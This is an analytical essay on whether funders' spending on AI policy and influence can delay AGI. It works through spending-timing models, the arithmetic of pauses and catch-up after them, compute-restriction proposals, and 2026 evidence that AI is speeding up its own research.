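# Can spending on AI governance and influence delay AGI, and should funders plan on it?

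## What would it mean to buy a delay?

Some philanthropists give money to lower the risk that advanced artificial intelligence does great harm. They worry mainly about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that can do nearly all intellectual work at least as well as skilled people. They have a fixed sum to give and do not know when AGI will arrive. They can fund technical research into making such systems safe, or efforts to influence how companies build them and how governments regulate them. They can also invest the money and spend more later, but AGI might arrive before they spend it.

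In *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, Cook and Corlouer (2022) define influence as the degree of control that the funder's side has over the development of AGI. This includes "soft" means, such as personal connections, and "hard" ones, such as passing policy. Their model, the best known of its kind, takes the arrival date of AGI as given, so no amount of influence can change it. That assumption matters because if influence can delay AGI, it gives everyone more time to work, including safety researchers.

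People in the field use "timelines" to mean a probability distribution over when AGI arrives. Cook and Corlouer cite the forecasting site Metaculus, where in October 2022 the crowd put a 25% chance on AGI by 2030, 50% by 2040 and 75% by 2072. Many forecasts have since moved to much earlier dates. One reason is a November 2026 report by METR, a research group that measures what AI systems can do. Its staff concluded that AI development at Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, was running very roughly twice as fast as in earlier years, mostly because AI models were helping. But Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, and Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes a sceptic who found that the report "is missing too much".

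Forecasters also put dates on different things. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, distinguishes an AI that fully automates AI research from one that can automate nearly all white-collar work, and only the latter comes close to AGI as defined above. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, puts the chance of fully automated AI research in 2027 at somewhat under half. He adds that a plan is bad if it needs more time than that, or if it has no fallback in case things take longer. A funder has to allow for both possibilities when spending.

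A delay is the difference between the date AGI arrives with some intervention and the date it would have arrived without it. Only one of those dates ever happens, which makes a delay hard to verify even in a single company's schedule. When Anthropic announced that it had put off training its next model by at least six weeks, the sceptical newsletter Tech Trenches pointed out in *Same Song, New Ticker* that nobody outside the company had seen the original start date. Nobody has an original date for AGI, so every claim about delaying it depends on a model of what would otherwise have happened.

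The question is timely in late 2026 because the people who run the laboratories have started asking for slower progress. In July, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies (those building the most capable systems) signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. The signatories include Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist. In September, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) called for companies to improve their models more slowly. Sam Altman, who heads OpenAI, agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" (quoted in The Indian Express, *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*). A funder who pays for slower AI is therefore no longer asking for something that every laboratory opposes. But these statements don't mean that anyone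 will slow down, and *Pacing the Frontier* describes intense pressure on each company and country not to do so alone.

### From money to time

For a grant to buy useful delay, five things have to happen:

1. The money buys influence.
2. The influence changes a rule or a company's practice.
3. The new rule or practice cuts an input to AI progress, such as computing power or research labour.
4. AGI arrives later as a result.
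5. The time gained makes the outcome better.

In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei 2026) outlined a federal law under which a company would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a significantly more capable model to improve its successors. A funder who supports the idea could pay for policy staff, public campaigning and election spending. If opponents outspend the funder, the money may buy no useful influence. Even if the funder gains influence, Congress may pass nothing, or may pass a law that it would have passed anyway. In either case, the spending would not have caused a delay.

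The third link is easy to overlook because a law can pass without causing much delay. Amodei proposes five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, outside evaluators embedded in the companies, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and pacing of the frontier as a whole. The first three mostly concern finding out what a model can do and whether its developer is behaving responsibly. A funder could help to pass all three and buy little or no delay, because the companies could go on using as much computing power and as many AI researchers as before. The money might still do good, since better testing may well make AGI safer when it arrives, but that benefit wouldn't come from delay. The waiting period, by contrast, stops companies for some weeks from using their newest and best AI to help build the next model.

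Whether AGI then comes later depends on how much that labour mattered and on who else keeps going. A US law binds US companies. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are about six or seven months behind American ones, and would be about 13 or 14 months behind if they could not learn from released American models and from efficiency gains that US companies have already proven. If those figures are right, slowing US companies would also slow Chinese ones to some degree. It concludes that US restrictions on inputs would take away a chunk of the American lead but not all of it.

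Carlsmith (2026) gives the basic case for delay in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*: "Safety progress takes time." Amodei thinks that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, provided that companies use it to advance alignment, the work of getting AI systems to do what people intend. He also thinks a slowdown in 2023 would have made little sense, because that year's models were too weak for anyone to learn much about the dangers from them. On his account, the value of a month's delay depends on when it falls and what people do with it.

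If each of the five links had an 80% chance of holding, independently of the others, all five would hold about one time in three. In practice, a link can hold partially, and the links are probably not independent, since a funder with enough influence to pass a law may also have enough to keep loopholes out of it. Still, we can learn little about the other four links from good evidence about one. A poll showing that voters want slower AI is evidence about the second link, but not about whether the resulting law would slow AI.

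### Four things people call "slowing AI"

People who agree that AI should slow down often mean different things, but hardly any of them mean switching off existing systems. Rodriguez (2026) points out in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* that governments could tomorrow stop companies from building anything more powerful, and everyone could still use ChatGPT as before. "Slowing down AI" can mean at least four things.

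**A later arrival date** is delay in the strict sense. For example, AGI arrives in 2032 when it would otherwise have arrived in 2031, regardless of what happens before then.

**A slower rate of progress** means that AI improves less per month while some restriction lasts. Amodei calls this pacing and says it does not involve halting training or technical progress. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) measures progress by time horizon, the length of task (in skilled-human time) that an AI system can complete with a stated reliability. In its model, halving the growth of computing power also halves the growth of the time horizon. The length of the delay depends on how long the slower rate lasts. If AGI would otherwise be three years away, one year of progress at half speed delays it by six months, and progress at half speed all the way to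 AGI delays it by three years.

**A pause followed by catching up** may delay AGI by much less than the length of the pause. One proposal for a long pause, the AI Futures Project's plan for cooperation between the US and China, would stop frontier development for a couple of years, according to Semafor's *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance*. How much delay such a pause would cause depends on what continues in the meantime.

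Suppose a law bans the training of frontier models for 24 months. During the ban, factories keep making chips, and researchers keep having ideas and testing them on small models. Together, this work produces as much progress as the field normally makes in 6 months. When the ban ends, companies have a backlog of unused chips and untried ideas (the field calls this an overhang), so they advance at double the normal speed for 14 months, until the backlog runs out and progress returns to normal.

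At the end of the ban the field is 18 units behind. It makes up one unit in each month of double speed, so after 14 months it is 4 units behind, and there it stays. If AGI was originally five years off, the two-year pause has delayed it by four months. The result changes if AGI was closer to begin with:

| AGI without the pause | AGI with the pause | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| in 60 months | in 64 months | 4 months |
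| in 30 months | in 36 months | 6 months |
| in 12 months | in 27 months | 15 months |

The same law delays AGI nearly four times as long in the last row as in the first, because AGI arrives before the companies have had time to catch up. But in the middle row, the last 24 units of progress take only 12 months, so society passes through the most dangerous stretch at twice the normal speed. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary*, a 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues for restrictions that instead slow AI through the critical stages and that regulators can adjust as evidence comes in.

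The gap between a pause and the delay it causes also appears in a forecast for an actual pause. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) used his group's forecasting model to estimate the effect of Anthropic's six-week postponement, during which research at the company continued. The model's median estimate was that dangerous capabilities would arrive two or three days later. Lifland thinks that figure is a little too low. Even if the delay were five times as long, the six-week pause would have delayed those capabilities by only about two weeks.

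**A later public release of a finished model** may not delay AGI, because the company can use the model for research in the meantime. Elon Musk endorsed Amodei's call in September and then added, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, that research was unlikely to slow but that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. ChinaTalk says this kind of measure "isn't pacing", since capabilities grow as fast as before. Holding models back might still slow Chinese developers, who would have fewer new American models to learn from, without slowing the leaders.

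Some people want AGI to be released later but not developed later. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in a working paper on the timing of superintelligence (Bostrom, 2026), judges the timing by the interests of people alive today, many of whom might live years longer with advanced AI. Under many settings of his models, the best course is to develop AGI quickly and then pause briefly before full deployment, which he describes as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". A funder who shares his view should not pay to delay the development of AGI, but might well pay for the power to keep a finished system in the laboratory.

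### Expected delay

A funder does not buy a law the way it buys a computer. It buys a somewhat better chance of a law. The natural measure is therefore expected delay:

*expected delay = added chance that the restriction passes because of the spending × length of the delay it causes*

Suppose a rule would delay AGI by 12 months, and a grant raises its chance of passing from 20% to 25%. The grant buys an expected delay of 0.05 × 12 months = 0.6 months, or about 18 days. Only the 5-point increase counts, because the rule had a 20% chance of passing without the grant. If the grant cost $30 million, the funder paid $50 million per expected month of delay, which it can compare with other uses of the money.

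The 12 months in this calculation should be an average over the ways the rule might turn out. A rule with a 70% chance of delaying AGI by 18 months and a 30% chance of bringing it forward by two months delays it by 12 months on average. Leaving out the bad cases would inflate the figure to 18 months.

Twelve months is also a long delay for one rule to cause. Lifland estimates that the 60-to-90-day waiting period would delay the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about 3.5 to 5 months, generously assuming that it started in January 2027 and covered every incremental improvement to a model. Raising the chance of that law by 5 percentage points would therefore add five to eight days of expected delay.

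The formula doesn't account for how useful a delay of a given length would be. It gives the same score, about 0.6 months, to a grant that guarantees an 18-day delay and to one that adds one percentage point to the chance of a five-year delay. Hardly any safety project could make use of 18 days. In five years, a university could train a new generation of researchers, and a government could set up an inspectorate and learn from its first mistakes.

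## How do models of when to spend treat influence?

A spending model calculates how much of a fund to spend each year, and on what. In the model Cook and Corlouer published in October 2022, a single imaginary funder controls all the money its community has set aside for reducing AI risk. Each year the funder spends some on research and some on influence, and keeps the rest invested. The funder tries to maximize the probability that AGI goes well, and users of the model define "well" (as no existential catastrophe, for instance).

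Influence builds up in this model much as knowledge does. A law, a friendship with someone at a laboratory and a stake in an AI company all add to a single number. A higher number raises the chance of success when AGI arrives but does not change the arrival date.

### The equations

Money (M), research (R) and influence (I) change from year to year. Let x be yearly spending on research and y yearly spending on influence, and let a prime mean "change per year". With Cook's own guesses filled in, the equations are:

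*M′ = rM − x − y*

*R′ = x^0.3 − 0.03R*

*I′ = c · y^0.2 · I^0.3 − 0.25I*

The fund earns interest at rate r and shrinks by whatever the funder spends. Cook set r at 20% a year in 2022, falling towards 8.5%. Most of the money came from effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources. The movement's donors had seen their combined wealth grow by about 21% a year since 2015.

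The exponents 0.3 and 0.2 represent diminishing returns. Doubling yearly spending on research produces 1.23 times as much new research, and doubling yearly spending on influence produces only 1.15 times as much new influence. Spending the same money faster therefore buys less. If we ignore the other terms, spending $500 million on influence in one year buys about 1.4 times as much as spending $100 million in one year, while spreading the $500 million evenly over five years buys five times as much.

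The last term in the research and influence equations is decay. Research loses 3% of its value a year and halves in about 23 years, as the systems it dealt with go out of use. Influence loses 25% a year and halves in about 2.8 years, because the laboratories where the funder has friends may fall behind, or new ones may appear. If the funder buys both eight years before AGI, about 79% of the research but only 14% of the influence is left when AGI arrives.

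Influence also makes further influence cheaper, since people deal more readily with someone they already trust. The factor I^0.3 represents this effect. Cook left out a similar factor for research because he saw reasons it could become either cheaper or more expensive as it accumulates.

Finally, c stands for competition. As more groups try to influence AI developers, and as more developers appear, each dollar achieves less. Cook set c at 1 in 2015 and 0.6 in 2022, with an eventual floor of 0.02. He and Corlouer say that at the floor, influence costs 50 times as much per unit as in 2015, but their equation implies a far larger increase. Because c multiplies the influence gained, not the dollars spent, and spending has diminishing returns, the funder has to spend 2^5 = 32 times as much to gain the same influence whenever c halves. At the floor it would have to spend about 300 million times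 as much as in 2015, so in effect nobody in this model can buy new influence late.

Research and influence together make up preparedness (S):

*S = (0.6 · R^0.3 + 0.4 · I^0.3)^(1/0.3)*

Preparedness is a weighted combination of the stocks of research and influence, in which each can only partly replace the other. One unit of each gives a preparedness of 1. Two units of research alone give 0.36, and two units of influence alone give 0.09. Cook thinks that making AGI safe is mainly a technical problem, but that nobody can solve it in practice without influencing the companies that build AGI.

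The probability of success, if AGI arrives at a given moment, follows an S-shaped curve:

*Q = 1 / (1 + exp(−l(S − S₀)))*

S₀ is the preparedness at which success has a 50% chance, and l sets how steep the curve is. In the "medium" difficulty case, success has a 10% chance if AGI arrives right away, and l is 0.10. One more unit of preparedness then adds about 0.9 percentage points. At a 50% chance it would add 2.5 points, and near 90% it would add 0.9 again. When preparedness is far below S₀, a funder may therefore do best to save until it can afford to raise preparedness to the steep part of the curve.

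The funder doesn't know when AGI will arrive, so it maximises an average over all the possible dates:

*U = ∫ Q(t) · p(t) · e^(−0.02t) dt*

Here p(t) represents the timelines, and the last factor is a discount rate of 2% a year, which accounts for the chance that some other catastrophe comes first or makes the work useless. At that rate, a success in 2100 counts for 21% as much as one in 2022.

Suppose AGI is equally likely to arrive in 5 years or in 15, and a spending schedule gives a 20% chance of success if it arrives in 5 years and a 40% chance if it arrives in 15. Then U is 0.5 × 0.20 × 0.90 + 0.5 × 0.40 × 0.74, or about 24%. A better schedule can raise the chances of success, but no schedule can change the arrival dates or their odds.

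### What the best schedule looks like

The equations have no simple solution, so Cook and Corlouer solved them numerically for three levels of difficulty and three sets of timelines. The first figure in each cell below is the average share of the fund to spend each year from 2022 to 2030. The figure in brackets is how much higher U is than if the funder always spent 2% on research and 2% on influence.

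| Difficulty of success | AGI median 2030 | AGI median 2040 | AGI median 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25% (+38%) | 18% (+18%) | 15% (+12%) |
| Medium | 30% (+39%) | 12% (+15%) | 10% (+12%) |
| Hard | 35% (+12%) | 8% (+6%) | 5–6.5% (+2%) |

They estimated that the community was spending at most 3% a year at the time, which is less than the rate in every cell of the table. The spread is widest in the bottom row, where success is hard. If AGI is near, the fund has no time to grow, so the funder spends a third of it every year. If AGI is far off, extra preparedness helps little at first, so the funder does better to let the money compound.

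In every cell, the spending splits about evenly between research and influence. This is weak evidence for an even split, because the result follows from guesses about how well one can replace the other. If they are perfect substitutes, nearly all the money goes to research, which decays more slowly and has milder diminishing returns. If they are very poor substitutes, the funder has to spend quickly on influence, because in Cook's inputs it starts with much more research than influence (after weighting each by its importance). Whatever the initial split, influence spending falls faster than research spending after the 2030s as competition grows.

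The model has about 40 free inputs, and Cook reports having spent "at least five minutes thinking about each, sometimes no more". He later let nearly all of them vary at random instead of fixing each at a best guess. In that version, the best constant spending rate was 4% to 6% a year, and the best simple two-stage plan was to spend about 8% a year until 2030 and 6% afterwards. These rates come from few samples. They are still higher than what the community was spending, but far below 35%. A funder who isn't confident in any single cell of the table should probably give them more weight than the headline range.

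Cook and Corlouer built a second model, in which the community spends its people, skills and trust instead of its money. It can use them to gain, for example, a favour from a developer or a policymaker. Favours lose value even faster than influence does in the main model, with 37% left after two years. If AGI is expected around 2040 or 2050, the community should therefore use up no more than about 3% of its capacity a year on such things and keep building more. If AGI is expected around 2030, the figure is 5% to 10%.

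In a follow-up, Cook asked how much a funder gains from having the right timelines. He compared a short set, with a median of 2027, and a medium set, with a median of 2039. The funder plans for one, discovers that the other is right, and switches to the best schedule for it. His summary gives a 40% gain for switching from medium to short timelines and 20% for switching from short to medium. But his worked example for the main model has it the other way round:

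- If timelines are really short, the right schedule raises U from 0.178 to 0.213, or by 20%.
- If they are really medium, it raises U from 0.127 to 0.172, or by 35%.

His discussion is consistent with the example. He finds that correcting timelines helps most when funders are wrongly confident in short ones, because they empty the fund too early. Changing one's confidence in short timelines by less than 10 percentage points gains little or nothing, so a delay of a few months probably wouldn't change the best schedule much either, even if it was valuable for other reasons.

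### The fire alarm

Users can also switch on what Cook and Corlouer call a fire alarm, when the funder learns for certain that AGI is, say, six months away and spends part of its remaining money in that time. U is 36% higher than without an alarm if the funder can spend 10% of the fund over six months, and 56% higher if it can spend 20% over a year. An alarm also raises the best rate of spending before it goes off, which surprised Cook and Corlouer.

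Cook guessed that the alarm would last half a year. He imagined that the leading laboratory has AGI but isn't deploying it for safety reasons, and estimated how far behind a less careful competitor would be. The model therefore includes a kind of waiting period, but its length depends only on how far behind the competitor is. Even great influence over the leading laboratory or the competitor doesn't give a funder more time.

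The economist Philip Trammell, commenting after what he called a quick skim, found an error in this part. Cook had assumed that money achieves less during the alarm and so had lowered the exponents on spending, from 0.3 to 0.05 for research. But a lower exponent reduces returns only if the spending figure is above 1, which depends on the unit of money. For example, the alarm makes research spending of $400 million a year much less productive if it is measured in millions (400^0.3 is 6.0 and 400^0.05 is 1.35), but more productive if it is measured in billions (0.4^0.3 is 0.76 and 0.4^0.05 is 0.96).

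Cook replied that the main results assume no alarm, and that he had counted in millions, so the penalty at least went in the right direction. His reply defends the table above but not the gains of 36% and 56%. Cook has since acknowledged that he never recomputed the results with a corrected approach. Trammell thought the model's approach was roughly right, but its mistakes were large enough to make the numbers unreliable.

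He also had a deeper objection, that looking for the best spending schedule makes sense only if the funder controls the whole AI safety budget and other actors, such as AI developers, behave independently of what it does. Otherwise, he wrote, the problem is a game in which everyone reacts to everyone else. Cook answered that funders in this field share a goal and can be treated as one actor. He also doubted that laboratories were putting more effort into capabilities because others were working on safety. The first answer is reasonable for 2022, when a few donors held most of the money. The second addresses only one way developers might react, and the purpose of spending on influence is to change their behavior.

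### Models without influence

Other models of whether to give now or later mostly leave out influence. In *Donation Timing Under Uncertainty About AI Timelines*, the blogger Michael Dickens (2026) asks how fast to spend his own charitable fund. Early gifts can compound and late gifts benefit from better information, so he would like to give the same amount every year until AGI makes his money irrelevant. If he knew that AGI was five years away, he would give 20% of the starting fund each year, or 10% if it was ten years away. If both are equally likely, he applies each plan to half the money, giving 15% of the starting fund a year for five years and then 5% a year for five more. With a full probability distribution over AGI dates and a median of seven years, he gives about 20% in the first year and less later.

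This calculation is simple enough to do by hand, yet its result falls within the range of Cook and Corlouer's 2030 and 2040 columns. Dickens leaves out investment returns because he expects them to be about 5% a year after inflation, which would hardly change the answer. He also doesn't distinguish between grants to researchers and grants to lobbyists.

An earlier model by Dickens gave much lower spending rates: a peak of about 3% a year if AGI arrives around 2050, and 5% a year even if it arrives within about a decade. Much of the difference comes from the value placed on money left over after AGI. In the earlier model, leftover money has value because a funder who survives AGI can still do good with it. When Dickens tried a version that gave leftover money no value, the recommended spending was much faster. Cook and Corlouer also give it no value.

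Trammell comes from a tradition called patient philanthropy, which favours waiting to spend. Wiblin, Lempel and Harris (2020) summarise his case in *How becoming a 'patient philanthropist' could allow you to do far more*, which is that a later donor can do more because invested money grows and knowledge improves. Trammell (2020) adds in *Discounting for patient philanthropists* that a patient funder who shares a cause with others has to allow for how its spending schedule changes theirs.

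*Dynamic public good provision under time preference heterogeneity* (Trammell, 2024) models two funders who pay for the same good, one more patient than the other. In the simplest settings, the impatient funder pays for everything early on and the patient one pays for everything later. The impatient funder also gains from moving first, because it can spend quickly knowing that the other will cover the later years.

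A benchmark in the same paper helps explain why AGI changes the advice so much. A spender with no partners, whose benefit grows with the logarithm of its spending, does best by spending a share of its fund each year equal to its discount rate, whatever the interest rate. At Cook's discount rate of 2%, that means a patient 2% a year. But if AGI has a 10% chance of arriving each year, which puts the median about seven years away, and money is useless afterwards, the effective discount rate and the best spending rate are both about 12%. Most of the disagreement between patient and hasty funders in this field is about how likely AGI is to arrive each year and whether money will be useless afterwards.

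The philosopher Will MacAskill argues that AGI is not a hard deadline for spending in *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?*, a podcast from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI. He says investments could return 10 to 100 times their value and AI workers would remove the difficulty of hiring good staff, so most philanthropic money should be spent during the explosion of AI progress instead of before it. Cook instead guesses that capital will most likely be useless by then, and favours more aggressive giving.

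In *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion*, Carol N (2026) says that a draft of MacAskill's suggested a large donor might give 5% of its current budget by the end of 2029. Carol N proposes 30% to 50%. Over the time remaining, MacAskill's figure works out to about 1.5% a year and Carol N's to 10% to 18%. One reason given for spending more now is that other donors are getting rich on the same AI shares. A billion dollars might be half of all the funding in the field this year. If it grows tenfold while the donors with AI shares start giving a trillion dollars a year, it will be 1% of the total.

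Influence matters in this dispute in a way that it doesn't in Dickens's or Trammell's models. Carol N thinks it extremely valuable to have wise leaders in the US government during the explosion, and donors can only help elect them beforehand. *We need unhobbled donors* (2026) likewise argues that a dollar buys things in 2026 that it can't buy in 2028, because the election will be over and candidates will have settled their positions. The piece is an appeal for faster giving, but elections do happen on fixed dates, and the competition factor c can't represent that because it falls along a smooth curve.

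### Inputs from 2022

Several of Cook's guesses are now out of date, most clearly the starting money. He estimated $4 billion for AI risk, about 15% of a total of $32.3 billion, and $17 billion of that total was Sam Bankman-Fried's fortune. His cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, went bankrupt less than three weeks after the model came out. Without his fortune, the same method gives about $2.3 billion. Cook said at the time that he hoped to rerun the model with less money and shorter timelines.

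Since then the available money has probably grown, because many people with shares in Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to give. Some of them can't sell yet, so part of the fund is out of reach, and its growth depends on the price of AI companies. A return that drifts smoothly from 20% to 8.5% describes this poorly. Cook and Corlouer found that a funder with ten times the money should spend a much larger share of it each year, because it can afford to aim directly for the steep part of the success curve.

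Timelines have shortened since 2022, when a median of 2040 was the middle case. Dickens's median of seven years, counted from May 2026, falls in 2033. By years remaining, the closest match in the table is the 2030 column, which was eight years away when Cook and Corlouer wrote. The estimate that funders spend at most 3% a year and the last data point for competition are also four years old. Carol N puts spending on the 2026 US elections alone at $20 billion, five times the model's starting fund.

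Shorter timelines and a larger fund both favour spending faster, but it is less clear whether they favour spending on influence. In the model, rising competition is a reason to buy influence immediately if research can't replace it, but to give up on influence if research can.

### The fixed date

Cook and Corlouer write that some interventions may delay AGI, such as policies to slow work on capabilities, but that the model "does not explicitly account for this feature of the world at all". They expected the omission to matter little because they thought funders' ability to delay AGI was probably too small to change the results, especially if AGI arrives soon. They were less sure about later dates.

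This is a judgement about how large a delay funders could cause, and they offer no calculation for it. It is somewhat plausible if AGI is close, since a funder with three years has little time to build influence and a legislature has little time to act. But a restriction that passes may delay AGI more if AGI is close than if it is distant, as in the earlier example of a two-year ban, because companies have less time to catch up before AGI arrives.

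For late AGI dates, the model's own numbers make delay look harder than the paper suggests. Only 4% of the influence bought in 2027 is left by 2040, and by then competition has made new influence almost impossible to buy. A funder could still have caused a delay if the influence had produced something durable in the meantime, such as a treaty or an inspectorate. The model leaves out this possibility because in it, laws count as influence and fade at the same 25% a year as friendships.

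The model includes only the research that the funder pays for, which Cook and Corlouer call probably its biggest weakness. If the model let spending delay AGI but still left out research by academics and the laboratories' own safety staff, it would undervalue the time gained.

They mention two ways to model influence as giving more time, but implement neither. The length of the fire alarm could depend on influence, and they expect this would shift spending towards influence. Alternatively, the timelines could depend on influence, so that p(t) becomes p(t, I(t)), but they describe this as more difficult.

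As of late 2026, nobody appears to have published a spending model of either kind. Dickens's new model takes timelines as given. So does *Neartermists should consider AGI timelines in their spending*, which divides a budget between charitable projects that produce benefits within a year and those that take longer. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) recommends that funders weigh the probability of each timeline against how much good they could do in it, which again treats the dates as scenarios to prepare for. Of these, only Bostrom's paper on the timing of superintelligence lets the date vary, but it treats the launch date as an entirely free choice that nobody has to raise money or win an election to make.

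## Which restrictions could slow AI, and by how much?

Companies make AI more capable by training larger models and by finding better algorithms. Both take computing power (compute). Finding better algorithms also takes researchers, and AI systems now do some of that work. A restriction delays AGI only if it cuts one of these inputs or makes it less productive.

### A rule for each input

Inspectors can count chips, so many proposals start with compute. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, describes two kinds of compute cap. Regulators could limit the operations a company carries out (for instance, to 10^21 a month) or the hardware it owns (for instance, to five H100s, a common AI chip). A company under a hardware cap can still do more computation by running the same chips for longer.

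Export controls reduce the compute available abroad. Amodei supports three bills on chip controls, as does Mowshowitz (2026) in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. The controls might slow Chinese companies, but they don't change when AGI arrives if an American company would have reached it first anyway.

Regulators could also let companies keep their chips but restrict how they use them. *How to pace the US frontier*, from the AI Futures Project, suggests that frontier companies spend at least 70% of their compute on running finished models for outside customers and 25% on safety research, leaving at most 5% for making AI more capable. Companies would have to publish the safety research, including most of the code, because regulators can't easily tell it from capabilities work. This would discourage companies from passing off capabilities work as safety research, since their competitors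 would get the results without paying for the compute.

Algorithms are harder to restrict because inspectors can't count ideas. The closest thing to a restriction is compulsory publication, which the group favours as part of an international agreement. If a company has to share every discovery, it gains less from making one. The group is more hesitant about imposing this on US companies alone. It also lists human researchers as a possible target for regulation, but has no proposal for them.

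The simplest rule for AI systems used as researchers is a ban. A milder rule would let companies use only models that finished training at least nine months earlier. Amodei's waiting period of 60 to 90 days is a shorter version of the same idea.

Licences can be tied to capability rather than to any one input. Amodei wants the government to be able to block a model's training, internal use or release if the risk to the public is unacceptable. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, would set thresholds for automated AI research. A company that passed one would face incentives to move compute and staff to other work, such as building applications.

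### Why progress might follow compute

The clearest estimate of what less compute would do comes from Whitfill, Snodin and Becker's *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*. They write the time horizon (Y) as a function of training compute (C) and algorithmic efficiency (A):

*Y = F(A · C)*

If A doubles, a company gets as much out of its chips as it would have got from twice as many. A itself grows through experiments, which use experimental compute (E):

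*A′ = k · A^(1−β) · E^λ*

Dividing both sides by A gives its growth rate, k · E^λ / A^β. The top of this fraction rises as companies run more experiments, and the bottom rises as they use up the easy ideas. If the top grows faster, algorithmic progress speeds up, which makes the bottom grow faster until both rise at the same rate. Growth then settles, with A growing λ/β times as fast as E. At the recent growth rate of compute, most of this adjustment takes only months.

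The last step is to ask how much the horizon grows when A · C grows by 1%. Call this γ. If training and experimental compute grow at the same rate, then:

*growth of Y = γ · (1 + λ/β) · growth of compute*

From 2019 to 2025, both the horizon and compute grew at steady rates, so γ must have been roughly constant. The factor multiplying "growth of compute" is then constant too, so if compute grows half as fast, the horizon also grows half as fast. They estimate γ at 0.454 and take a λ/β of 0.95 from earlier work on OpenAI, which makes the factor about 0.89. Each 1% of growth in compute therefore brings about 0.9% of growth in the horizon.

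This applies to a company's total research compute. A law that capped only the size of individual training runs would violate the assumption that C and E grow together, because a company could use the spare chips for experiments.

These equations leave out human researchers. When Whitfill, Snodin and Becker add them in an appendix, halving compute growth slows the horizon's growth by about 45% instead of 50%. This implies that compute growth accounts for about 90% of progress and staff growth for the other 10%, so a hiring freeze would slow AI by only about 10%.

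### Testing it on two families of models

The theory predicts that if algorithms stay the same and only training compute varies, the horizon will rise as a straight line on a graph with logarithmic scales. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker tested this on Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 models. Within each family, the models differ in size but share nearly the same training method. They inferred Qwen's horizons from scores on other benchmarks and measured Llama's directly, though less carefully than METR normally does.

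With one slope for both families and every benchmark, compute explained 91% of the variation within the groups. The points levelled off at the top, possibly because Meta trained every size of Llama 3.1 on the same amount of data, which isn't the best use of compute at every size. Correcting for this raised the share explained to 95%.

That is a good fit over a roughly 10,000-fold range of compute, but there are only 30 data points, and the authors don't consider the evidence decisive. The test also covers only half the theory. It shows what happens when a company trains a bigger model with known methods, but it doesn't test whether experimental compute determines how quickly companies find new methods. The untested half matters about as much for a policy that restricts compute, because λ/β is close to 1. The framework gives an estimate of about 3.5-fold algorithmic progress a year, with a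 95% confidence interval from about 2-fold to 37-fold.

The projections use OpenAI's own forecasts of its spending on compute, in which growth slows from about 2028. AI then reaches one-month tasks at 50% reliability in 2033, instead of 2029 on the simple trend. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years, because AI reaches that milestone later and more of the progress towards it has to happen after compute growth slows. If the levelling off at the top is real, the delays are longer, and one-week tasks at 50% reliability come seven years late instead of two.

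Investors may slow compute growth even without a law, because larger clusters take longer to build. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, estimates that each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year between starting a project and releasing the product. It expects a trillion-dollar cluster around 2035 instead of 2030. A law that limited compute growth to what investors would have paid for anyway would cause no delay, so a funder can't credit a compute law with all of the four or seven years of delay.

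### From two days' work to a month's

Suppose a law halved compute growth, starting today. The law might set a cap that rises over time at a rate regulators can adjust, as *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary* suggests. For an AI system that can do 16-hour tasks, task length must double 3.4 times to reach 167 hours, about a month of full-time work.

The law would delay AI less if AI is progressing faster. METR's earlier estimate had horizons doubling every seven months. *METR Time Horizons* reports growth of about tenfold a year after METR updated its tests in 2026, which means a doubling every 3.6 months. If we round that to four months, the climb to 167 hours takes 13.5 months without the law and 27 months with it, a delay of 13.5 months. With doublings every seven months, the climb would take about 24 months without the law, and the delay would also be about 24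 months.

Unlike slower growth, a one-off cut in compute causes a fixed delay. In the same model, a company that loses four fifths of its research compute falls behind by the time it takes to grow fivefold again, then continues at the old rate. We can use this to roughly estimate the delay from the AI Futures Project's 70% and 25% minimums. The group assumes that some of the safety research helps capabilities anyway, so the remaining 5% works like 10%. If a company now uses half its compute to make AI more capable, that's a fivefold cut. OpenAI's research compute has grown at nearly the same rate as time horizons, so if it doubles about every seven months, the delay is about 16 months. The company's actual share could be quite different from half, which would change the delay.

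### When AI does the research

These calculations all assume that AI doesn't speed up its own development. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker say their results hold only while compute, not labour, limits algorithmic progress. Their data end in 2025, and in 2026 the assumption started to look doubtful.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of capability and attributed it to reasoning models. METR estimates that Anthropic is working at about twice its earlier pace, though METR wouldn't be surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause this speedup. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR attributed about 80% of the speedup to AI, with a lot of uncertainty.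 If progress can double while compute growth stays the same, progress is not strictly proportional to compute growth.

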